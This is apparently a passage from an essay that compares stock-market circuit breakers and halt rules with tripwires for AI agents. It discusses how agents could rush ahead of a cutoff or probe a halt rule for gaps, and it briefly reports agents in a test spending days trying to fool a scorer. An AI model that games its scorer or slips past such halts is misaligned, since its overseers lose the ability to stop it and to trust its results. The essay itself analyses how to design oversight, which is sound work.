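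In January 2017 the SEC approved a change to the restart rules so that no exchange may resume trading in a paused stock until the stock's main exchange has reopened it (Markets Media and Federal Register, *Joint Industry Plan Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness*, 2017). A company running many copies of an agent could use a similar rule, so that one copy cannot restart while people are still investigating the others.

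### Racing the halt

China's experience in 2016 suggests that traders may also react to a trading halt before it happens. On 4 January, the first day of China's new circuit breaker, the index fell 5% and trading stopped for 15 minutes. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) reports that investors then hurried to sell before a 7% fall could close the market for the day. The index reached that limit seven minutes after trading resumed.

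On 7 January it took one minute, according to DW's *China shares trade suspended*, and the exchanges were open for less than 15 minutes in all. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days in use. According to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, the regulator thought the breaker had amplified volatility.

Economists call this rush towards a limit the *magnet effect*. Suppose a trader expects to get a 0.5% better price by selling gradually through the day than by selling everything now, but to lose 5% if the market closes first. Selling everything now is better once the chance of a closure exceeds about 9%. Each early sale lowers the price and raises that chance for everyone else. The Chinese limits were only two percentage points apart, so the rush could develop quickly.

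The surge in trading before the second halt fits the magnet effect, but two days are weak evidence for it. The news that caused the first 5% fall might have caused the next 2% anyway. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that a regulator's spokesman said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. A stronger test would compare these days with equally bad days when no limit was near.

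A model that samples candidates independently can't rush to beat a cutoff, because it writes each one without knowing how the session is going. An agent that can see how close it is to a cutoff might rush its remaining steps, so engineers have some reason to hide that information from it. The comparison with traders is only an analogy, since agents don't fear losing money overnight.

### What a price can show

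The signal for a market halt is easier to monitor than the signals for most other tripwires. A price is a public number that software can compare with a limit in a fraction of a second, although it can be out of date, as happened on 24 August. The scheduling logs, by contrast, contained no number that would have revealed the skipped transactions.

An exchange can also halt trading after a large price move without deciding whether the move is justified. Few people want a stock to lose 10% in five minutes, so a short pause does little harm even when the news is real. But a sudden rise in a search's score is ambiguous, because either a breakthrough or an exploit can cause it.

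Some market errors can also be reversed. After the crash of May 2010, exchanges cancelled trades in securities that had fallen 60% or more. An agent's operators can't undo a password leak or take back an email that somebody has already read.

### Whether traders look for gaps

The official reports only partly support the idea that traders are less likely than agents to look for gaps in the halt rule.

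On 6 May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in individual stocks whose prices were moving too fast, while other exchanges kept trading normally. Some people told regulators that orders went to those other exchanges instead of waiting, which drove prices down further. Others thought the slowdowns helped by attracting buyers. The preliminary findings don't settle the question. If orders did go elsewhere, traders didn't have to look for a loophole, because ordinary routing software sends orders wherever they can trade immediately. For an overseer, the result would still be much like deliberate evasion, because stopping activity in one place would have moved it to another.

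The stub quotes are closer to an exploit than the actions of the Chinese sellers, who obeyed the halt and sold before it took effect. A bid of one penny met the wording of the requirement to quote prices but defeated its purpose. That requirement was not a halt rule, but the stub quotes show that trading firms will use a gap in a rule when full compliance is expensive.

None of these cases shows a trader repeatedly testing a halt rule until something got through. Investigators were looking for the causes of crashes, so they could have missed such attempts, but traders also have good reasons not to make them, because they can lose money on a failed attempt and regulators can identify and fine the firm. An AI search uses little computing on each failed candidate, and the agents in OpenAI's July test looked for ways to fool a scorer for days. A threshold that works on traders may therefore be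 less reliable against a search.
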